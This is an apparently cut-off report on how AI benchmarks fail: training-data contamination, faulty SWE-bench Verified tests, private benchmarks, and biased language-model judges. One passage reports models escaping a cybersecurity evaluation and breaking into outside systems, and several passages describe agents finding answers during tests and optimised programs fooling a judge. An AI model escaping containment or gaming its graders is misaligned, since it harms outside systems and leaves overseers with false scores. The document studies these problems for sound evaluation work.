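Developers usually filter training data for text that matches known benchmarks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that removing the exact questions can leave paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data that lead to the same answers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such material in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording differs. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same thing.

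They searched all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the main training text for the passages closest in meaning to each item, and had a language model judge whether each passage was a duplicate. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

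Spiesberger and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because the judge missed many true duplicates. But it also marked up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample as duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated passages would almost certainly yield at least one false duplicate. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, so the CodeForces figure depends on how well that model removed false duplicates. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates.

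To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table gives the model's accuracy on the half whose duplicates it had seen, then on the other half. MuSR contains reasoning problems set in stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) |
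|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28–39% / 28–37% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, so it must have learned something about this kind of problem and not just the individual answers. The duplicates included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model increased the gains, so some of the improvement may come from Claude's reasoning. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data contained about half of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, an error its developers have since fixed.

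A second experiment used less contamination. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included duplicates at the same rate, with four for each item in half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher in accuracy on the other half than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training.

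They describe this dose as realistic, but it comes from MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The 10 or 11 points are an estimate of what would happen if MuSR had as many duplicates as MBPP, not a measurement of how much contamination raised any published score.

A gain on unseen items may also be a real gain in skill. Spiesberger and colleagues consider it shallow if scores on a related benchmark stay flat, as they did for MuSR. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on that related benchmark, where guessing would give about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. For MBPP, accuracy on the comparison benchmark, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so in programming, training on semantic duplicates had much the same effect as ordinary practice.

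### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two separate problems with the benchmark. Its tests reject some correct repairs, which makes scores too low. Models have also trained on some of its tasks, and this contamination can make scores too high.

OpenAI found the faulty tests by auditing 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, and others checked for fixes to different bugs.

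The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If an honest solution could never pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. GPT-5 knew the correct repair, so for the strongest cases a second judge checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID, which resembles the recall of values from keys in Singh's experiment. On SWE-bench Pro, another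 coding benchmark, the same procedure found fewer and weaker traces of contamination and no complete repair.

These results show exposure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it affected or how much it raised any score. The closest evidence is 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. If GPT-5.2 would have failed all 31 without exposure, they added 6.2 points to its score. The true effect could be smaller, because some solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because exposure may also have helped on easier tasks.

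The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original code can pass, while an equally skilled one that doesn't remember it will fail. Fixing the tests would therefore remove some of the advantage of contamination, even if the models' training data stayed the same.

### What defeats each protection

Authors often respond to contamination by keeping new items private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only one of five routes by which information about the answer can reach a model:

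- Direct contamination means that the items themselves, in any wording, are in the training data. Private items prevent it as long as they stay private.
- Derivative contamination comes from the documents behind the items. If an author builds a private medical test from published case reports, a model may have read the reports.
- Temporal contamination occurs when the model's training data include the outcome it is supposed to predict.
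- Distributional contamination means that the model has seen so many similar problems that it can follow a familiar pattern instead of reasoning as the test intends.
- Acquired contamination happens during the test, for example when an agent finds the answer in a file or on the web.

The last route depends on the run, so a benchmark's author can't rule it out in advance. Blocking the network helps, but may fail against a very capable agent. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave the models an answer key.

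The five categories are hard to apply consistently. Two outside coders applied them, along with three other reporting items, to 29 system cards and evaluation papers. Their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest values arose partly because hardly any document discussed those types of contamination, but the coders also disagreed about when the acquired type applies. The taxonomy may still be useful as a checklist for authors, since none of the 38 documents in the wider sample covered all five types.

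The table compares the main protections by what they prevent and what can defeat them.

| Protection | What it prevents | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Training on recognisable copies | Paraphrases and independently written duplicates |
| Private items | Training on the items | Public source documents, known outcomes, familiar patterns, logging of the items during a test |
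| Fresh items | Training on the items or outcomes before the test | Familiar patterns, and the next model's training data |
| Generated items | Memorising a fixed set of answers | Training on output from the same generator |
| Resistant formats | Using the published file as ordinary training text | Recovering the question from the file |

Models can score much lower on fresh items than on older ones. GPT-4 reportedly solved 10 of 10 older CodeForces problems and none of 10 recent ones. But Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that this approach needs a constant supply of new items, and that scores on changing items are hard to compare over time.

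A generator reduces the work by producing new items automatically. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) generates puzzles hidden in collections of invented letters and receipts. The software proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that removing any clue would allow another. Because every clue is necessary, this also guards against some of the shortcuts that a partial-input baseline tests for. Eisner concedes that a developer could train a model to learn the generator's patterns from its output.

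A published generator can supply the practice material that a benchmark's author wants to keep out of training. In the MuSR experiment, fine-tuning on regenerated versions of half the items raised accuracy on the other half from 66% to 86%. This suggests that regenerating items from a published generator does not remedy distributional contamination, although Angulo and colleagues list it as a remedy. The generator is still useful for measurement if the author also changes the pattern itself and reports the scores on both versions.

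Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question as numbers instead of text. These numbers are the internal values that a model computes when it reads the question and then uses to write its response. The question's author would translate the values for other models and publish the answer in plain text. A model could then answer the question, but a developer would not have the question's text, which ordinary training requires.

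The proposal requires that the numbers produce nearly the same output as the original question and that nobody can practically recover the question from them. These requirements conflict because, if a model responds to the numbers as it would to the question, someone could append an instruction to repeat the question and record the reply. Providers of commercial models would also have to accept such numbers as input. Until someone solves these problems, private items are the more practical choice.

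### Public and private benchmarks

Keeping test items secret protects them but makes the results harder to trust. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, look for errors in the answer key and question whether the items measure the advertised skill. With a private benchmark, outsiders depend on the organisation that runs it, which may also sell services to the companies whose models it ranks. Secrecy is also incomplete, because a commercial model's provider may log the items during a test.

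Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose publishing a benchmark's design but keeping its content secret. The design includes the skill the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that skill. The content includes the questions, answer key and scoring rules. They base this on the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's tests of face recognition software also use secret data and publish detailed results.

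This is a sensible compromise, but it would hide faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers found them by reading the tests, which count as content under the proposal. A published description of the benchmark's purpose would not have revealed that one test required a particular function name. Outside auditors could inspect the content in confidence, or the author could publish each set of items after retiring it. Either option would allow serious errors to be found later, though not everyone could check a score when it appears.

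Private testing also reveals information each time an author repeats it. In a second paper, *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and tests a random selection of them. If the developer can't predict the selection, its best strategy is to improve on everything that might come up. But after each round, it sees which tasks the evaluator chose and learns where to concentrate its effort.

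Suppose there are *N* possible tasks and the evaluator uses *k* of them in each round. Let *B* be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss in average performance across all tasks after *t* rounds, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 per round, the limit is about 0.36*B* after five rounds. After 17 rounds it exceeds *B*, the largest possible loss, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. The evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks per round, but this makes the scores noisier, since their variance is roughly proportional to 1/*k*.

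In this model, developers learn which kinds of task the evaluator uses, so the leak occurs even if the answers stay secret. Suppose the edge-first team tests models on a new private batch every month, and every batch contains only threshold errors. A developer that notices this can train its model on threshold errors and neglect the other extreme inputs that the method is supposed to catch. New items of the same kind would not prevent this. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that its earlier tests missed.

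## When does a model judge end up confirming itself?

Private items keep the questions and the answer key away from a model, but its open-ended answers still need a grader. If the grader is also a language model, it may share some of the tested model's tendencies. Suppose the edge-first team uses one model both to write the reviews and to grade them. If that model tends to present its checks as a numbered list, it may also give numbered lists more credit for tracing the inputs when it grades. A high score would then be weak evidence that the reviews are good.

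This circularity can arise in four ways.

| Form | What the judge and the system share | In the edge-first benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge scores answers from its own model or model family | One model writes the reviews and grades them |
| Preference leakage | The judge's model produced training data for the system | The reviewer is a small model trained on reviews by the judge's model |
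| Judge as component | The system uses the judge's signal to choose or improve its output | An agent drafts five reviews and submits the one that the judge scores highest |
| Shared authorship | The judge's model, or its maker, also wrote the items or reference answers | The judge's model invented the bugs and wrote the answer key |

Vocabulary bias is a different problem, because it can occur whichever model wrote the answer.

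### Bias or better answers?

A judge that ranks its own model's answers first may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four families answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above the competing ones in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight judges together also ranked it first, so much of this preference may be justified. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but its answers were the weakest of the eight, so the low rate doesn't show that it was unbiased.

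Ansari and colleagues therefore compare how different judges rank the same answer:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive bias means the model's own judge placed the answer higher than the other judges did. Answer quality cancels out because every judge sees the same text. All eight judges had a positive bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In 1,600 simulated conversations with patients, one by each model for each of 200 scenarios, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

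The formula slightly exaggerates the effect because the other judges are biased too. A judge that moves its own answer up by *x* positions pushes the other seven answers down by *x*/7 on average. If all eight judges do this, the formula gives *x* + *x*/7, so an average of 1.22 corresponds to a shift of about 1.07 positions.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison shows that the judges disagree, but not that any of them is wrong. A model that favors short answers will probably write them and rank them highly, but physicians might prefer short answers too. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their blinded physician review, so nobody knows which judges were closer to physicians' opinions.

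### Comparing the judge with people

Human scores can provide the missing reference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. The same nine models also rated the answers. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

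judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *γ* × [own answer] + *λ* × [same family]

Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The values of *a* and *b* differ between judges to allow for strict and lenient ones. *γ* is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers at the same human score, and *λ* is the extra credit it gives to other models in its family.

In one simulated example, *b* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge scores the other model's answer at 0.40 and its own at 0.65. The bias can also hide a real difference. If people scored the judge's own answer at only 0.2, the judge would score it at 0.41, almost the same as the other model's answer.

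On the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but the gaps between models were also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, similar to the size of the bias, on a scale where most scores were above 0.9.

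The estimate relies on human scores to measure quality. If these are noisy, they miss some real differences in quality, and the regression may count those differences as bias. The estimate also assumes that, apart from self-preference, the judge rewards the same qualities that people do. If a judge rewards long answers more than people do, and its own model writes long answers, a general preference for length will look like self-preference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates here, but a general preference for a certain style could also look like self-preference.

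### Criteria that a program can check

When a criterion has a verifiable answer, we can see directly which verdicts are wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used two benchmarks with such criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas, and the paper's LiveCodeBench sample has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged whether each answer met each criterion, while a program determined the correct verdicts.

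For every judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated the share of failed criteria that it wrongly marked as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models:

ratio = wrong passes for own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but statistically significantly so for only two. GPT-5's ratio, for instance, was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20.15.

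GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed faulty programs by unrelated models, and its ratio can be large even if it rejected most of its own faulty code. A strong programmer's mistakes might also be harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained enough of its failures to compare.

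That check rules out mistakes that are hard for everyone to catch, but not those that are especially hard for GPT-5 to catch. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a wrong program and then, as a judge, approve it because of the same misunderstanding. This could produce a high ratio even if the model has no preference for its own style. The score would still be too high, but disguising the style of the answer would not correct it.

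Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, which tests medical chat assistants with 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check whether a reply has the right tone, so they used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own replies 4 to 5 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than criteria about accuracy did. A majority vote can be wrong, so these figures are weaker evidence than those from IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

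### Training data from the judge's model

A judge can favor another model that was trained on the judge's output. Developers often train small models on answers written by a larger one, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested what happens when the larger model then acts as the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three larger models then compared the fine-tuned models' answers in pairs.

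Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. The preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ × [(WR(*i*, *i*) − AVG(*i*, *j*))/AVG(*i*, *j*) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − AVG(*j*, *i*))/AVG(*j*, *i*)]

where AVG(*i*, *j*) is the average of WR(*i*, *i*) and WR(*i*, *j*). Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. Gemini's student has the mirror image of these results, so the score is 20%. The table gives the average scores on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

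| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures how differently two judges treat the same two students, so a value near zero doesn't prove both judges are fair. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 may have such similar preferences that each favors the other's student as much as its own. In that case, adding LLaMA 3.3 as a second judge would do little to correct GPT-4o's bias.

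Li and colleagues define three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or they belong to the same family. The next table compares these cases for GPT-4o and Gemini, using Mistral models as students.

| Relation between the judge and the data's author | Score |
|---|---|
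| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student. The bias was almost as strong as before, although the new student had never trained on the judge's own text. An author who checks only the immediate source of a model's training data would miss this connection, and developers rarely disclose even that source.

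The judges apparently responded to style. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task matched 82.4% of answers to the correct student out of three. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%.

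The bias also depends on how the student learns. It grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data. It was much lower, at 5.2%, when the larger models only chose between pairs of answers that the student had written. When the larger model's answers served only as examples in the prompt, the bias score was slightly negative.

Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. The two leaderboards differ in many other ways, and three related models are too few to isolate the cause.

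### When the system contains the judge

Search engines provide the clearest example of a system that uses its judge's signal. BM25 ranks documents by how well their words match a query. Dietz points out in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that if an evaluator defines the relevant documents as BM25's top 20, BM25 gets a perfect score. A better method that finds a useful document outside those 20 would lose points for it.

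In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) simulated the same circle with a language model. They used 60 search systems from a 2024 evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of shared search tests. The judge, UMBRELA, grades how relevant a document is to a query. For the original systems, rankings from UMBRELA's grades agreed well with rankings from human grades. They then sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and repeated the comparison.

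| Systems | Kendall's tau | Pairs that people and UMBRELA put in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 60 original systems | 0.84 | 8% |
| The same 60 after sorting | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20 after sorting | 0.44 | 28% |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order, which gives the 28% in the last row.

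Sorting the results by UMBRELA's grades improved them according to the human assessors, so the technique is useful. But UMBRELA's grades overstated the quality of the sorted results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with those grades but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

The fall in tau probably overstates how much the circularity reduced the judge's reliability. Sorting the results of all 60 systems by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and nearly equal systems are harder to rank even with an unbiased judge. The simulation is also an extreme case, because each system used exactly the grades that later determined its score. But neither point explains the inflated scores. One of the original systems, which already contained a language-model judge, shows a similar gap, scoring 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human grades.

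A judge can pass a validation study and later become unreliable without changing. Researchers compare its ratings with people's on existing systems, few of which contain a similar judge. Developers then learn that such judges improve their systems and start to include them. Dietz argues that each round of evaluation therefore needs new human judgments of the current systems.

### Items and answers from the judge's model

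Shared authorship can also penalise the best systems. If a model writes the reference answers and a stronger system finds a correct solution that the model missed, the judge will mark it wrong. Dietz and colleagues cite Soboroff's warning that the model that writes the answers limits how high a performance can be measured. In the edge-first benchmark, a reviewer who finds a second, unplanned bug would earn no points for it, or might lose points for a false alarm.

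Having people write the answer key or rubric doesn't always prevent circularity, because a model may still guess the criteria from the question. Dietz and colleagues suggest testing this by having a model guess the criteria, replacing the human ones with its guesses and checking how much the ranking changes. A person who writes the rubric after seeing the runs can create a similar dependence without using a model.

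*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measures how often coding agents produce exploitable code. A council of four models helped construct the tasks, and three of them were also among the nine models tested. To limit this circularity, Steinberg and Gal separated the search for tasks, their selection, their validation and the final evaluation. An execution oracle, rather than a judge, decides whether the finished code is exploitable.

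The three council models produced exploitable code in 60.1% of tasks on average, and the other six in 69.9%. Steinberg and Gal say that the council models trailed the others, but a lower rate is better for a coding agent. So the gap of almost 10 points could mean that helping to build the benchmark gave the council models an advantage, or just that they write safer code.

With only nine models, the gap could also be due to chance. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine, 13 (15%) give a gap at least this large in either direction. Steinberg and Gal rightly conclude only that they found no detectable advantage at this sample size, and they explicitly don't claim to have ruled out circularity.

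### Hidden names, new prompts and calibration

Hiding the models' names, the easiest precaution, does little against self-preference. The judges in the medical study weren't shown the names. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 questions with the names visible, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Removing the scoring rubric didn't help either, as the bias was 1.26 positions on 100 questions without it.

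Li and colleagues tested several other remedies on comparisons that people had labelled. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred an answer from one of its students, and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other answer. Without any remedy, the difference was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing the answers each raised it slightly, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. The most effective remedy was to measure the bias on a separate set of examples and adjust the scores for it, which reduced the difference to 7.3.

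### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority vote of several judges, usually from different model families. In a panel of five, one judge's bias affects the verdict only when the other four are split evenly. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20% of the criteria an answer fails, but 40% when the answer is its own, and that the judges' errors are independent. A panel of five would wrongly pass 5.8% of failed criteria if none of its members wrote the answer, and 8.9% if one of them did. The bias adds about 3 percentage points of error, compared with 20 for a single judge, but the panel is still 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when one of its members wrote the answer.

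Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern on IFEval, where a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families. Ignoring criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced the bias. A benchmark author who drops such criteria should check what remains, because the dropped criteria may be the ones that needed a judge in the first place.

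Real judges don't make independent errors. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* notes that models from different families still learn from much of the same text, and that a developer can train a system against a whole panel as easily as against one judge. Dietz and colleagues recommend leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system being tested. This would remove the bias in the example above, but only if the author knows which models are related.

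### Human labels

People can give an independent verdict if they reach it before seeing the model judge's. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to adopt it, even when it was clearly wrong. They suggest inserting errors into the model's labels and checking whether the assessors notice them.

Agreement on a leaderboard isn't enough to validate a judge. In one study of conversational systems that Dietz and colleagues describe, people and automatic measures ranked the systems in the same order, but their agreement on individual answers was only between 0.12 and 0.61, depending on the measure. A judge like this might rank the current systems correctly and fail on the next ones, so anyone validating a judge should also report agreement on individual answers.

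### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads a persuasive wrong answer may accept its reasoning. In commit-first judging, the judge solves the task and records its own answer before it sees the candidate's, and it accepts the candidate's answer only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an experiment by Zhou in which a judge that reasoned step by step with the candidate's answer in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, and commit-first judging reduced this to 1.2%. Of 24 default judge configurations that Gozel examined in popular evaluation software, nine used the step-by-step method and none used commit-first judging.

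Gozel then tested how well the method resists optimisation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs for a small Python task, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next eight. After twelve rounds, there were 96 programs. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct. The table shows how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs per condition.

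| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the programs wrongly merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge cited the responsible line as a reason for full marks. The commit-first judge wrote its own correct solution, and the false passes disappeared. On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed text, so it rewarded programs that did the same. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's solution. In the other, they passed 95.8%. Two further tasks showed no effect because the programs were correct from the start.

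Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks in advance and checking its solutions with hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8. The model failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the poor result there. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and commit-first judging worked perfectly on that task. With a true success rate of one in three, it would have committed to a correct solution in both runs only about one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to show that a mediocre judge is safe, though they can identify a hopeless one. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, describes the work as a controlled demonstration, not a survey.

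Commit-first judging may also make self-preference worse if the judge's errors come from misunderstandings it shares with the system it is judging. A system built on the judge's own model is more likely than others to reach the same wrong answer, which the judge would then accept as a match. The method needs a task with a recognisable right answer. In the edge-first benchmark, the judge could name the defect before reading a review, but doing so would not help it determine whether the reviewer had traced the inputs.

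For this part of the score, the team could have people grade a random sample of reviews, half from the judge's model family and half from other families. Suppose the judge scores reviews from its own family 0.6 points higher than the people do, and the other reviews 0.2 points higher. The 0.2 points of general leniency affect all models equally, and the remaining 0.4 points estimate the family bias, assuming the judge otherwise rewards the same qualities as the graders. The team could subtract 0.4 points from the scores of models in the judge's family, but would need to measure the bias again whenever the judge or the systems change.

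## Does the judge reward a framework's vocabulary instead of its use?

In the edge-first benchmark, the rubric and the treatment's prompt share the method's terms, so a review can earn points by repeating them without checking any inputs. Correcting for the judge's model family doesn't remove this vocabulary bias. Hiding from the judge which arm wrote the review doesn't help either, because the terms are still in the text.

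### A precedent in essay scoring

Programs that grade student essays have had this problem since the 1960s. Their inventor, Ellis Page, distinguished a quality, such as good word choice, from a measurable stand-in for it, such as the share of uncommon words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares the stand-in to a private library, whose owner is probably well read but could have bought the books just to fill a wall.

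In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote a program called BABEL that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools. The site's scoring program, e-rater, gave 16 of them the top score of 6. Those scores reflect length as well as vocabulary, since e-rater rewards both and 14 of the 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words.

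Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at the company behind e-rater, confirmed the weakness on a larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, most of which scored 4 or 5, then trained a detector that told BABEL essays from real ones without error in 41,260 test cases. Perelman objects that students can't run BABEL in an exam but can memorise long words. The evidence on whether memorised words raise scores is mixed. In an earlier experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of scores unchanged, but 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

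The detector recognises one kind of fake essay but doesn't change what the scoring program rewards. E-rater adds up weighted features such as word length, whereas a language-model judge can follow an argument. The judge would probably reject BABEL's nonsense, but it might still give credit for plausible terms used without substance.

### A Popperian coding prompt

İşcan tested for this by prompting a coding agent to treat its program as a conjecture, design severe tests that would probably expose any fault, give each test a severity score, and revise the program before answering. The prompt is based on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it.

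If such a prompt appears to improve code, there are at least three possible reasons. The Popperian procedure may work, any orderly prompt may have the same effect, or the judge may be rewarding words such as "severity". İşcan compared seven conditions to separate these explanations, and recorded the hypotheses and thresholds in a public version history before collecting each stage's data.

| Condition | What the model receives |
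|---|---|
| Task only | The programming task |
| Labels only | The task and Popperian section headings, with no procedure under them |
| Labels and steps | The same, plus a numbered procedure |
| Labels, steps and severity | The same, plus a formula for scoring severity |
| Full prompt | The complete Popperian instructions |
| Placebo | General advice on good programming, about as long as the full prompt and without Popperian content |
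| Opposite | Instructions to look for confirmation that the program works |

The first five conditions add one component at a time. The placebo shows whether any long, sensible prompt would help as much.

İşcan scored the conditions in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, used a ten-part rubric worth 20 points to grade outputs for three hand-written cases. An execution oracle ran programs for the HumanEval+ problems against about 764 unit tests per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one program for each problem, and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, wrote eight. The table gives İşcan's reported results for each condition.

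| Condition | Judge's mean score (of 20) | Claude: problems solved | Qwen: solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 4.62 | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Labels only | 9.11 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Labels and steps | 13.22 | – | – |
| Labels, steps and severity | 14.00 | – | – |
| Full prompt | 14.38 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | – | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The judge's score rises with every addition. Headings alone add 4.49 points and the numbered procedure adds another 4.11 (p = 0.004), while the severity formula adds only 0.78 (p = 0.137). The full prompt therefore scores highest, but in the unit tests it solved the same number of problems as the headings alone, 156 of 163 with Claude and 93 of 164 with Qwen.

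This mismatch doesn't prove that the judge is biased. The two kinds of score come from different tasks, and an output that follows the method can reasonably score higher on a rubric about method, even if its code is no better. More direct evidence comes from the sentinel, a fake output that deserves no credit for substance.

### The sentinel and the halo ratio

İşcan's sentinel contained the severity labels but no code and no procedure. The halo ratio compares its score with those of genuine outputs from the same condition:

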